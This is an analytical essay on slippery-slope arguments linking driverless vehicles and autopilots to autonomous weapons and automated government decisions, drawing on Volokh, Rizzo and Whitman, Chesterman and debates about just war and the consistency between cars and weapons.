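# Slippery-slope arguments about delegating decisions from automated to autonomous systems

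## The argument and the kinds of machine decision it links

In a slippery-slope argument, someone opposes a first step that is acceptable in itself because they think it would eventually lead to an unacceptable one. One such argument is that once people accept automation in transport where lives are at stake, such as aircraft autopilots, driverless trains and cars that steer themselves, they will end up letting machines decide whom to kill in war and how to govern. Some people offer this as a reason to resist driverless cars. Others take it as a reason to give up campaigning against autonomous weapons, since we have already taken the first step.

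The argument links an autopilot, a naval gun and a computer that refuses welfare claims. How closely related they are depends on what the machine takes over in each case.

### Automated and autonomous

An automated system follows rules whose results its designers can largely foresee. An autonomous system chooses among actions without a human approving each choice, in conditions that nobody has fully specified beforehand. Cruise control is automated because it holds a speed while the driver supervises and stays in charge. In *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2019) calls a vehicle autonomous when it can make decisions without input from the driver, and adds that there may be no driver.

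Automated and autonomous systems differ in degree. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) describes technical autonomy as "relative and gradual", meaning that a system has more or less of it with respect to human control. He distinguishes this from the stronger notion in philosophy, which treats autonomy as the basis of responsibility and personhood. A driverless train can have a fair amount of technical autonomy without raising the question of whether the train is to blame for a crash.

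People also disagree about where on the scale the word "autonomous" should begin, and they disagree enough to move the same machine from one side of the line to the other. Phalanx is a good test. It is a gun, first deployed in the 1970s, that serves US Navy ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI from the study of how people work with machines, runs it through several definitions. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx passes. A framework that Kaber proposed in 2018 asks for more, including "self-governance", the freedom to define goals and form a strategy, and there Phalanx fails. Schraagen thinks that it also fails a definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which he reads as requiring a system that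 learns. (This reading is open to doubt, because their wording makes the ability to change its own rules optional.)

Schraagen himself points out an awkward result of the demanding definitions. Hardly any existing weapon counts as autonomous under them, yet those classed as merely "highly automated" are just as lethal. The less demanding definition is more useful for judging a slippery slope because it covers weapons that armed forces already have. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition does not require artificial intelligence, and Phalanx works without it.

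### What a person hands over

Delegation means letting a machine make an individual decision that a person used to make. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, similarly defines the degree of automation by how far authority shifts from the operator to the system. At the low end the system offers options that a person can accept or reject, and at the high end it acts without real-time authorisation or oversight.

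That authority can be split into three questions: who sets the goal and the rules, who makes the individual decision, and who can stop it. A machine can take over one of these roles without the others. Conn (2017), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, gives an everyday example. Most of us let a map application choose the route, and many people look forward to a car that drives itself, but a car that chose the destination would be another matter. It would be setting the goal, rather than deciding how to reach one the passenger had set.

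Schraagen draws a similar distinction for weapons. He calls the selection and engagement of targets "platform autonomy", and the question of what the system should do, and within which constraints, "mission autonomy". He assigns mission autonomy to people, often hundreds of them. He also argues that a loitering munition, a missile that circles over an area until it finds a target of a given class, remains under human control because people program the class, and that it differs only superficially from an ordinary guided missile. This overstates human control. Programming a type of radar into the software settles the class of target, but which radar the missile will hit, and who will be standing next to it, remains open until the missile finds one. The political scientist Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars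 and will destroy its target whether that target is on a military base or on top of a school. People still set the rules for such a weapon, but they no longer make the individual decision to strike.

Horowitz also imagines a battle-management system that would set the goal itself. It could decide whether to attack, plan the operation and direct other forces to carry it out. In 2016 no such system appeared to exist, even in research.

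Writers on automation describe a human's control over a machine by their place in a loop. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can watch and stop the machine, and a human out of the loop does neither. Car engineers use a finer scale, the six levels of driving automation that the Society of Automotive Engineers first published in 2014. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car helps with one function, such as keeping a steady speed. At level 2 it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away but must respond when the car signals them to take over. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a stop if nobody responds, but it drives itself only within its operating domain, the places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which it is approved. At level 5 it needs no human input anywhere.

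The two scales do not match exactly. Chesterman equates levels 1 and 2 with a human in the loop, levels 3 and 4 with a human "over" the loop (his word for "on"), and level 5 with a human out of the loop. Strictly speaking, this overstates the human's role at levels 2 and 4. A level 2 driver watches and can step in but does not approve each use of the brakes, so he or she is on the loop. A level 4 car needs nobody to watch it while it is inside its operating domain.

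Weapons raise the same problem. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between a human being on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree. In its example of a sentry gun, the commander has some control because he or she can switch the gun off, but nobody can follow and react at the machine's speed. For this reason the entry classes Phalanx and the Israeli rocket-defence system Iron Dome as out-of-the-loop systems. Horowitz describes the same family of ship-defence guns as "human-supervised" because the operator has an override switch. The two sources differ on whether the power to stop the machine still counts when it may come too late to use, not on how the hardware works.

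### The five steps

With these distinctions, the argument can be stated as a chain of steps. The last step uses the term "governance decision", which means a decision by a public authority that fixes a person's rights, duties or benefits, or sets public policy. A governance decision is binding when it takes effect without an official's approval.

| Step | Who sets the goal and rules | Who makes the individual decision | Who can stop it |
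| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Driver assistance under supervision | The driver | The machine, for speed or steering | The driver, at any moment |
| B. Driverless vehicles in a limited area | The passenger chooses the destination; operator and regulator fix the area | The vehicle | The vehicle can stop itself; nobody on board need be ready |
| C. Weapons that shoot down missiles unaided | Operators, who set limits such as speed and angle of approach | The weapon | An operator with an override switch, if quick enough |
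| D. Weapons that select human targets | A commander | The weapon | An operator or nobody, depending on the design |
| E. Machines that make binding governance decisions | A legislature or an agency | The machine | An official, often only after the event, if the law allows a challenge |

Steps A to C are old. Chesterman notes that autopilots and driverless light rail have long run without active human control in limited circumstances. According to Horowitz, an operator normally controls the targeting and firing of ship-defence guns, but can switch on an automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person could handle. More than two dozen militaries had such guns in 2016, many with that mode. The guns have caused little controversy. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) attributes this to the strict parameters the systems work within and cannot change, and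 to the few legal or ethical problems raised by shooting at ordnance.

The political fight is over step D. In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss these systems, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. The prohibition on targeting humans would in effect stop the chain between C and D.

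Harpy falls between those two steps. It is an offensive weapon, whereas Phalanx is defensive, and it may kill people, but it searches for radars. Other cases would fit between other steps, and the slope looks more gradual as they are added.

At least two things vary along the chain: the share of the decision that the machine takes over and the kind of decision it is. Autonomy does not rise at every step. A weapon at D need not be more autonomous than one at C, since the difference is in what it shoots at. At E autonomy may even fall. Chesterman remarks that a program which applies rules written by people, for instance to determine who is eligible for a benefit, would not normally count as truly autonomous. Australia's "Robo-debt" scheme, which calculated and collected supposed welfare debts from 2015, applied rules in this way, and its decisions mattered a great deal to the people who received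 the notices. *Beyond Killer Robots* separates the two factors for military uses and predicts the least public support where full autonomy and lethal force coincide. Anyone who argues that each step is a further move in the same direction has to specify which of the two factors they mean.

### Two conclusions from one premise

The argument rests on the conditional claim that if people accept A, they will come to accept D and E. One party concludes that we should refuse A, because D and E are intolerable. The other concludes that because we have accepted A, D and E will come and resistance is wasted effort. Both inferences are valid, but both depend on the conditional, so anyone who rejects it need not accept either conclusion.

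The forward version is common in debates about weapons, although it seldom begins with cars. Chesterman reports that many commentators regard growing autonomy on the battlefield as inevitable, and he cites a 2013 paper by the lawyers Anderson and Waxman whose subtitle begins "Why a Ban Won't Work". The article in E-International Relations also assumes that a ban will fail, and quotes a former chair of the UN expert group on these weapons, who thinks the economic, political and security drivers are "simply too powerful to be rolled back". But its author is alarmed by this, and expects weapons that are effective and ready to deploy to take priority over accountability.

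There is also a forward version of the argument that involves no prediction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) responds to the view that only a human being may decide to take a life by saying that people already delegate many life-and-death decisions to automated systems such as air-defence networks. The challenge is to name a principle that permits C but rules out D. This is a fair challenge, but a person could resolve the inconsistency either by giving up the objection to D or by reconsidering whether C is acceptable.

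*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on automation and nuclear weapons, briefly rejects the whole idea of inevitability. It argues that rapid commercial progress in AI opens up opportunities for armed forces, but that they "have a choice" about how to use them. This denies the conditional, at least in its causal form, though the point needs more support than a single sentence.

### Who defends the whole chain

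The five-step chain is a reconstruction. Authors tend to defend one of its steps, and it is hard to find a text that defends all five in order.

Among works that start from transport, *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) comes closest to this argument. It considers the claim that humans should stop driving altogether once cars can drive themselves, extends the case to other industries, and finds it "unclear where the line should be drawn". But it moves from driving to dating, careers and the choice of where to live, and the final harm it describes is people no longer directing their own lives, rather than machines killing or ruling them.

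*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the later steps of the argument and explains what drives them. Organisations that refuse to rely on AI fall behind competitors that do, so people entrust it with more and more critical decisions, until armed forces cannot do without it either. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". This is a slippery-slope argument, though the paper does not call it one. Its first step, however, is software that writes emails and handles administrative tasks, rather than driverless vehicles.

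The phrase "slippery slope" itself appears in an argument that starts further along, around C. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes a *Politico* report that some AI scientists believe the Pentagon has "already started down a slippery slope" by rushing AI into defensive systems, with decisions about nuclear war as the endpoint.

Many other texts discuss both cars and weapons without arguing that one leads to the other. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018) opens with self-driving cars and calls the harm from machines built to kill much more pressing, while Brookings' *Why the government must help shape the future of AI* treats the two as separate case studies. Chesterman covers transport, weapons and public administration at length, and compares them to distinguish problems of risk, morality and legitimacy respectively.

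The dates make the whole chain hard to defend. Phalanx went to sea in the 1970s, but Chesterman places the realistic prospect of autonomous cars on public roads in the 2010s, so the public's experience of driverless cars cannot have led navies to let a computer fire the gun. Autopilots are old enough to have influenced the navies, but somebody would have to show that they did. Lawmakers were also already worried about something like E in 1978, when France prohibited administrative decisions based solely on the automatic processing of a personal profile.

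## What makes a slippery-slope argument strong or weak

The claim that accepting driverless cars leads to machines that kill and govern can mean two things. The argument from consistency is that anyone who accepts the cars has no principled reason to refuse such machines. The causal argument is that accepting the cars makes such machines more likely, whether or not anybody has a good reason to adopt them.

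A slippery-slope argument may claim that consistency requires a further step, or predict that people will take it, and either claim can be true while the other is false. If a philosopher found a convincing difference between a car that brakes and a weapon that fires, that would answer the argument from consistency, but it would not stop a government from buying the weapons. If nobody could find such a difference, people might still keep using the cars and refusing the weapons, because people often hold inconsistent views. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) argues that a line we could draw offers little reassurance unless other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw it in the same place. He therefore defines a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which a decision you might like ends up "materially increasing the probability" that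 others will make a decision you oppose.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, hold that slippery-slope arguments can be strong or weak depending on their content. The most important part of the content is the process by which the first decision makes the later one more likely, which the legal scholars Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, say such an argument needs. Critical-thinking textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy, which the psychologist Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, describes as an argument that might seem convincing but shouldn't be. Some slippery-slope arguments deserve the label. For example, "First driverless trains, then killer robots" leaves out the process and so gives nobody a reason to believe it. It is also a mistake to treat "more likely" as if it meant "inevitable".

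### How one decision makes another more likely

In the simplest process, the first step makes the next one cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering street cameras, where 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent recordings, and 60% want cameras with both. Among the 80% who want some form of cameras, 30% would vote no because of the price. A proposal for the full system would therefore get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for cameras alone would pass with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, price no longer deters anyone, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they most oppose, although nobody has changed their mind.

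Know-how can have the same effect as hardware. A government that has spent years fixing the faults in a modest programme can more credibly promise to run a bigger one. Laws can have this effect too. American police aren't allowed to search every house for guns, but if owners have to register their guns and the government later bans guns, a judge may well grant a warrant to search the home of a registered owner who hasn't handed theirs in.

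A desire for equal treatment can also lead people from one step to the next. In Volokh's example, a state pays only for public schools, and a reformer proposes vouchers that parents can spend at private schools. Changing the law takes 55% of the vote. Vouchers for all private schools would get 50% and fail, while vouchers for secular schools only would get 60% and pass. Extending them to religious schools afterwards would also get 60%, because some voters dislike vouchers but dislike discrimination against religious schools even more. Their demand for consistency changes the outcome, even though most voters see nothing wrong with treating the two kinds of school differently. For this to work with cars and weapons, some people would have to dislike letting machines decide but dislike an inconsistent rule even more, and it isn't obvious that many do.

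A first step can change attitudes as well. People have little time to work out what is right, so they take the existence of a law as some evidence that it is a good one. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers someone dialled without first getting a warrant. When Congress debated similar tracking of email and web browsing in 2001, most people on both sides assumed that the telephone ruling was correct and argued only about how similar the internet was to the telephone. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where people have no firm views, trust the institution that made the decision and see the subject as one for experts, though he calls these conjectures unproven. Vehicle automation seems to fit that description better than killing, about which more people probably have firm views.

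An option can also gain support just by ending up in the middle. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants thought a mid-range camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, participants preferred the mid-range one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. In the same way, a proposal that looked extreme before the first step may look moderate after it, because an even more extreme proposal is now being considered.

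Tolerance of small changes can produce a slippery slope without anyone being persuaded. Few people would object to a ban on .50-calibre rifles, because few people own one and the ban would do little by itself. Opponents who protest loudly look like extremists, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. A committed minority can then win a series of changes that voters would have rejected as a package. Volokh claims only that this sometimes happens, and he accepts that a series of small changes can also provoke more opposition than one large change.

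He adds two processes that involve political strength. If a country legalises marijuana but bans advertising for it, the new industry will have the money and the motive to lobby against the ban. A group that wins one vote may also find the next one easier to win, because legislators conclude that its opponents are weaker than they had thought.

Volokh's voting figures show that slippery slopes are possible, but don't measure how common they are. In a different electorate, where 30% want no cameras, 40% want cameras only and 30% want cameras with face recognition, the slope disappears if voters at each extreme prefer cameras only to the opposite extreme. The middle group can then vote with one side to install the cameras and with the other to keep out face recognition. His historical examples are suggestive at best. Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia,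 but he says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

Vermont offers better evidence, because the court that took the later step explained why. Some people had called it "arrant nonsense" to think that a hate-crime law would lead to acceptance of gay marriage. In *Baker v. State*, Vermont's supreme court then held that same-sex couples must have all or most of the rights of married couples. Part of its reasoning was that the legislature had already passed laws on adoption by gay couples, discrimination and hate crime. Even so, Volokh concedes that the court might have reached the same result without those laws.

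### Vague words and gradual series

Rizzo and Whitman describe a slope that a person could slide down alone, which comes from an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repeating the step you can "prove" that one grain is a heap. The puzzle depends on the word "heap" being vague, with clear cases at both ends and no sharp boundary between them.

In one version of the argument, a judge has to decide whether to take some action in a series of cases. Each case has a place on a scale from 0, where the action would clearly be wrong, to 1, where it would clearly be right. The judge treats two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart, and decides similar cases alike. The judge takes the action in a case at 0.95, so also takes it in the next case, at 0.9, and then at 0.85, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, where the action is almost clearly wrong. The mistake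 is to assume that similarity carries over from one pair of cases to the next. The cases at 0.95 and 0.85 are both similar to the one at 0.9, but they are not similar to each other.

The direction of the slide depends entirely on where the judge starts. If the first case had been at 0.05 and the judge had refused to act, the same reasoning would have led to refusal all the way up the scale. The same problem arises with delegation to machines, because "autonomous" is a vague word and the cases form a series, with Phalanx and Harpy among the intermediate ones. Step-by-step reasoning can lead from accepting cruise control to accepting a weapon that hunts people, or from refusing that weapon to banning cruise control. A gradual series is therefore no evidence that people will slide towards more autonomy. An argument that they will needs a reason why precedents will accumulate at one end of the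 series.

Rizzo and Whitman think sliding down the slope is more likely when decision-makers disagree about a rule's purpose and when its key terms are vague. They add that a term can be clear in theory and still vague in practice if nobody has the information needed to apply it. Judges then fall back on comparing each case with the last one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that accepting one case shifts the boundary of a category. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) reports an experiment in which psychology students read a story where the Finnish government protects land from building if it contains an "unusually high number" of large animal species. The students read that areas with 259 and 224 species qualified and that areas with 149 and 114 did not. Some also read that an area with 218 species qualified, and others that an area with 194 did. They then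 decided whether an area with 179 qualified. Of the students who had seen 194 accepted, 11 out of 15 said it did, compared with none of the 15 who had seen 218 accepted.

Another 30 students read the matching slippery-slope argument, that protecting the area with 218 (or 194) species would lead to protecting the one with 179. They found it more convincing when the number was 194, rating it 4 on average, compared with 2.6 for 218. So people found the argument stronger in the same conditions in which others moved the boundary.

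The result is less alarming than it may sound, because the students had no definition of "unusually high" and had to infer one from the examples. A count of 179 species is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218, so both groups drew a sensible conclusion from what they had seen. The students were also classifying fictional land on a single numerical scale, in groups of 15, with nothing at stake. By contrast, a driverless car and an autonomous weapon differ in several ways, and most people already have a view about killing.

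*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments, which again found that a slippery-slope argument is stronger when people put its starting point and its end point in the same category. They are more likely to do so when the two are similar. By that standard, an argument that goes from cars to weapons is weak, and one that goes from a weapon that shoots at missiles to one that shoots at radars is stronger. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) counts only a few lines of empirical work on slippery-slope thinking, one of which found that the same argument can be more or less persuasive depending on who makes it.

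### Why an arbitrary line can hold

Any line drawn through a smooth series of cases will look arbitrary, but people may still keep to it, because there can be a good reason to draw a line somewhere in a range even when there is no reason to prefer one point to the next. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of the voting age. Nothing special happens at eighteen, and a student who turns eighteen just after an election misses a vote that a slightly older drop-out can cast. But any other age in the same range would be just as arbitrary, and people accept that there has to be a cutoff.

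A fixed cutoff holds because officials apply it without comparing each case with its neighbours. Rizzo and Whitman consider a rule that the state may not execute a murderer with an IQ of 70 or below. A court only has to check the score. The rule itself is vulnerable, because someone can always ask why a score of 70 should spare a person when 71 would not. Its defenders have no good answer and may become discouraged.

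One remedy is to turn the rule into a presumption. If the law presumes that someone with an IQ of 70 has an intellectual disability, a prosecutor who seeks the death penalty has to prove that this defendant does not. Pointing out that 70 is hardly different from 71 proves nothing about the defendant. The presumption also allows for exceptional cases, which reduces some of the pressure to change the rule. Legislators can protect the rule further by requiring a large majority to change it.

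Rizzo and Whitman borrow another device, the "entrenched" abstraction, from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. American courts count marches and many other activities as speech, and once something counts as speech, they generally don't weigh its value against the harm it does. They end up protecting some worthless speech, and accept this because it makes the protection hard to erode. The equivalent for weapons would be a rule that a person must approve every attack on people. Commanders would follow it without asking each time whether the machine would have chosen better.

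A line is easier to hold when it matches a difference that people already care about. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes such a line, between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects, though it will still have hard cases, such as Harpy.

### Whether people can stop later

Many people are impatient with slippery-slope arguments because such arguments seem to depend on future decision-makers being fools. They reason that if we can tell a driverless car from an autonomous weapon today, we will still be able to in twenty years, so we can take the first step now and refuse the last one when somebody proposes it.

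Volokh replies that the "we" in this objection refers to two different groups. The people who accept the first step and reject the last may be a minority, and others will make the later decision. In the camera example, the voters who wanted only cameras could see the difference at every stage, but they were 20% of the electorate. Rizzo and Whitman give the same reply and add that the first step can change the incentives of the people who took it, so that they are still free to refuse the next step but have more reason to accept it.

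This is a good reply to the claim that slopes cannot happen, but it doesn't show that any particular slope will. Someone using it against driverless cars would have to say who will decide about autonomous weapons, and why accepting the cars would change their decisions. Defence ministries choose weapons, and they have their own reasons to want autonomous ones.

Another objection is that the people who take the last step may be right. They will know more than we do and will presumably think the step is good, so it is odd to protect them from it by our standards. Many people today think Vermont's slope led somewhere better. Rizzo and Whitman answer that we can reasonably care about the values and circumstances of later generations. Whether that answer is enough depends on how the change comes about. People have learned something if they come to trust machines with more decisions because the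 machines have done well, but if they do so because the equipment is already paid for or because nobody was paying attention, their acceptance is no evidence that the step is good. Volokh points to a case in between, in which people credit a policy with an improvement that had another cause and then extend the policy.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Volokh breaks the decision about a first step into three questions: how much you like it, how much you dislike the later step, and how likely the first is to lead others to the later one. These can be combined into a test. Let S be the first step, E the bad end, L the cost of the bad end and B the benefit of the first step, with L and B in the same units. (The letters have nothing to do with the labels of the five steps in the chain.) P(E | S) is the probability of the bad end if people take the first step, and P(E | not S) is its probability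 if they don't. Then refuse S only if

[P(E | S) − P(E | not S)] × L > B

People who make slippery-slope arguments often show that the bad outcome (E) is likely after the first step (S) without considering how likely it would be if the step were not taken, P(E | not S).

As a hypothetical example, suppose four links lead from the first step to the bad end, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the one before it has happened. The probability of reaching the bad end is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, so it is less likely than not even though each link is likely. For the whole chain to have a probability of 0.9, each link would need a probability of about 0.97.

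Now suppose that the bad end can also come about by a separate route, with a probability of 0.35. The chain makes a difference only in the remaining 0.65 of cases, so S adds 0.65 × 0.41, or about 0.27. If the separate route has a probability of 0.8, S adds only 0.2 × 0.41, or about 0.08. With a cost of 100 and a benefit of 20, the verdict changes:

| Probability of the bad end without S | Probability with S | Added by S | Expected cost of S | Verdict if S is worth 20 |
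| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 41 | Refuse |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 27 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 8 | Accept |

The conclusion reverses when the probability of the separate route is about 0.51. This calculation assumes that the chain and the separate route are independent. If the same pressures drive both, such as cheaper sensors or a rival's army, the chain will tend to succeed in the cases where the bad end would have happened anyway, so S adds even less.

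The test is useful even though nobody knows the real probabilities, because it shows which of them people are arguing about. It also seems to match roughly how people judge these arguments. In another experiment in their 2006 paper, Corner and colleagues asked 60 students to rate arguments about matters such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. The students found an argument more convincing when the bad outcome was more probable and when it was worse. The experiment did not confirm that people multiply probability by badness, as the test does, but the researchers suspect it was too small to detect this.

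The test creates a problem for anyone who opposes driverless cars on the grounds that autonomous weapons are inevitable. If the weapons are coming with or without the cars, P(E | not S) is 1 and refusing the cars would not prevent them. The argument works only if the weapons are likely with the cars and much less likely without them. The naval guns of the 1970s count against this because they were developed independently of driverless cars.

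The opponent could also accept the cars and weaken a later link. Volokh notes that a firm barrier further down can make a first step safe to accept, and that without one people may reject a useful step out of fear. Suppose a treaty cut one of the four links from 0.8 to 0.3 and left the separate route at 0.35. S would then add only 0.10 to the probability of the bad outcome, an expected loss of 10, and would be worth taking.

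People who think a ban on autonomous weapons is futile need a different comparison, between the probability of the weapons with a ban and without one. Our acceptance of automation in transport may be a reason to think the weapons are likely without a ban, but we can infer little from it about how much a ban would reduce that probability. If a ban reduced it from 0.62 to 0.30, the benefit would be 32 on the same scale, before subtracting any downsides of the ban itself.

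## If a car may decide, why not a weapon? The argument from consistency

The argument from consistency does not depend on any of these probabilities, because it makes no prediction about what armies or governments will do. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A driverless car makes choices that settle who gets hurt.
2. We may let it do so because it hurts fewer people than human drivers do.
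3. No morally relevant difference separates the car from a weapon that chooses its targets, or from an agency's computer that decides claims.
4. So we may let these machines decide too, once they do it better than people.

Anderson and Waxman (2015), in *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars*, come close to making this argument for weapons. They point out that several kinds of civilian machines will need instructions about when to act in ways likely to kill. People who have learned to trust driverless cars may then demand "as a moral matter" that armies use similar technology to reduce the harm of war. Whether to allow it is "largely a question of whether such systems work or not, and how well".

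The conclusion follows only if premise 2 gives the whole reason for allowing the car. If we also allow the car because of what cars are for or whom they serve, we might still have no good reason to allow a weapon, even one that outperformed every soldier. Most of the dispute is therefore about premise 3, but the premises about cars are also weaker than they look.

### What a driverless car decides

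Anderson and Waxman's example is a car that must either hit a school bus, probably killing many children, or drive into a wall, probably killing its own occupants. A human driver would have no time to weigh the lives at stake, and negligence law does not require drivers to sacrifice themselves. But a manufacturer can make this choice long before the car leaves the factory. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, expects engineers to object that such trade-offs were well beyond the cars of the time, which still had trouble identifying objects ahead.

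The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a more realistic example of how a car's choices determine who gets hurt. She was pushing a bicycle across a road when an Uber test car hit her. According to Chesterman, the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. It did not brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking to make the car behave less erratically. Engineers had accepted a greater risk of missing a real hazard on every trip in return for fewer false alarms, but no human or machine had singled out Herzberg.

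Premise 1 is true if "choices that settle who gets hurt" includes settings like this one, but false if the phrase means that the car picks someone to hurt. Even in the school-bus case, the car chooses the collision its designers consider less bad, and it would avoid both if it could. A weapon that selects human targets does pick people to hurt. The argument rests on an equivocation if the phrase has the wide sense for cars and the narrow sense for weapons.

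### Why people allow it

Premise 2 combines a claim about safety with a claim about justification. The safety claim can be tested with crash statistics. Chesterman reports that more than a million people die in traffic accidents each year, mostly through driver error. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, although a machine that never gets tired can still make mistakes that no human driver would.

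The claim about justification is doubtful even if the cars are safer. Uber was testing its car on a public road before anyone could know whether it would hurt fewer people than human drivers. Because people want to get around, they have also put up with the deaths that human drivers cause. Even Dombrovszki (2021), who thinks that people judge cars and weapons by a double standard, says in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that most of us accept the risks of driverless cars because they promise to make everyday life so much easier. That reason is convenience, and it applies to weapons only if they offer something comparable.

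Better performance is not always enough to justify handing over a decision. A robot surgeon with a lower complication rate than any human surgeon still must not operate on a competent patient who has refused. Premise 3 has to rule out a similar limit for weapons and government agencies.

### Objections that apply to cars as well

Dombrovszki defends premise 3 for weapons by arguing that nearly all the objections to them would also rule out driverless cars. He means weapons that no human supervises, so he does not count Phalanx, whose actions an operator can veto.

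Critics say that autonomous weapons could malfunction, or that someone could hack or steal them. Dombrovszki replies that the same is true of cars, and that a car that hits a crowd might injure dozens of people. Critics also say that a machine can't reliably tell a civilian from a fighter. Dombrovszki doubts that this is harder than driving through a city, where the car has to understand a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the rules, watch for pedestrians in unexpected places and perhaps decide whether to exceed the speed limit by 10%. Another objection is that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful death, but the same problem arises when a driverless car kills someone. Philosophers treat it as a puzzle to solve when they discuss cars, but as a reason for a ban when they discuss weapons. Dombrovszki concludes that without a morally relevant difference, we should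 either welcome autonomous weapons along with other potentially lethal AI or reject all of them.

The argument from consistency works against a critic whose only objection is that software can fail. It works less well against someone who thinks autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to go to war by putting fewer of their own soldiers at risk. On this point, Dombrovszki compares the weapons to gunpowder, steam power and nuclear bombs, which also gave one side a sudden advantage. The comparison may be awkward for a critic who accepts other new weapons, but it gives no reason to think that accepting a driverless taxi commits anyone to accepting autonomous weapons.

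His comparison with city traffic also leaves out the enemy. In a footnote, he accepts that camouflage and deception are normal in war but says they make no difference here because everybody wants a clear distinction between combatants and non-combatants. But Dombrovszki himself mentions guerrillas who fight without uniforms, and they can benefit when the other side mistakes them for civilians.

### Killing without a reason

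Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had already noticed the double standard in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They looked for objections to autonomous weapons that would hold however good the weapons became and preferably would not apply to driverless cars, and they proposed two.

One of the two objections to autonomous weapons is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, because any rule will meet a case that its writers did not foresee. A machine that only follows rules will therefore sometimes get moral questions wrong. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) calls this the "anti-codifiability" objection. It rejects some of the ethical and metaphysical assumptions behind both objections and finds the case against autonomous weapons weaker than Purves and colleagues might like. The problem with rules would also affect a car that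 has to choose between hitting a bus and hitting a wall.

Their other objection applies even to a weapon that decides as well as a person. Just war theory, which concerns when war is justified and how to fight it, traditionally requires a state to go to war with the right intention. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to each soldier's decisions about life and death. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion. He isn't cruel. He follows orders, spares civilians and uses no more force than the law allows. But he never treats the fact that an act would harm someone as a reason against it. They argue that if there is something wrong with sending him to kill people, there is also something wrong with sending a machine, which can't act for moral reasons either.

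Like weapons, cars can't act for moral reasons and sometimes make decisions that kill. Purves and colleagues answer that a car's purpose is peaceful and that it will rarely face such decisions, whereas weapons will make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies to both points. On frequency, he says that enemy combatants are legitimate targets, so only the accidental deaths of non-combatants should count, and by that measure cars and weapons differ only slightly. This assumes what he needs to prove, because the sociopath example is meant to show that there is something wrong with how the sociopath kills legitimate targets.

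Dombrovszki agrees that the difference in purpose is real and suspects that it explains why people dislike these weapons. But a state fighting a just war is entitled to use weapons, and it may use autonomous ones to protect civilians and end the war sooner. This may be a good defence of the weapons, but it does not support premise 3, because it depends on the rights of a state at war, which have nothing to do with cars. To block the argument from consistency, a critic only has to show that the justification for cars does not apply to weapons, even if weapons have a justification of their own.

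Dombrovszki's best reply is that soldiers obey orders, so it may be enough for the commander to act with the right intention, and that an army might want a weapon without moral feelings because it will follow those orders exactly. This is plausible if the commander has chosen the target, but less so if the commander has chosen only an area and a type of target, because he or she then has no reason for killing this person rather than another.

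*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) instead compares the machine with real soldiers, who sometimes act badly. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This will convince readers who would rather face the sociopath than a soldier bent on revenge. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the objection unsound.

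Purves and colleagues say that the lack of right reasons counts strongly against the weapons but could be outweighed, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than human soldiers. This concedes a good deal to conclusion 4. They also admit that their objection might apply to driverless cars, and say that perhaps no autonomous system could meet the standard for life-and-death decisions, in which case consistency would count against the car rather than in favour of the weapon.

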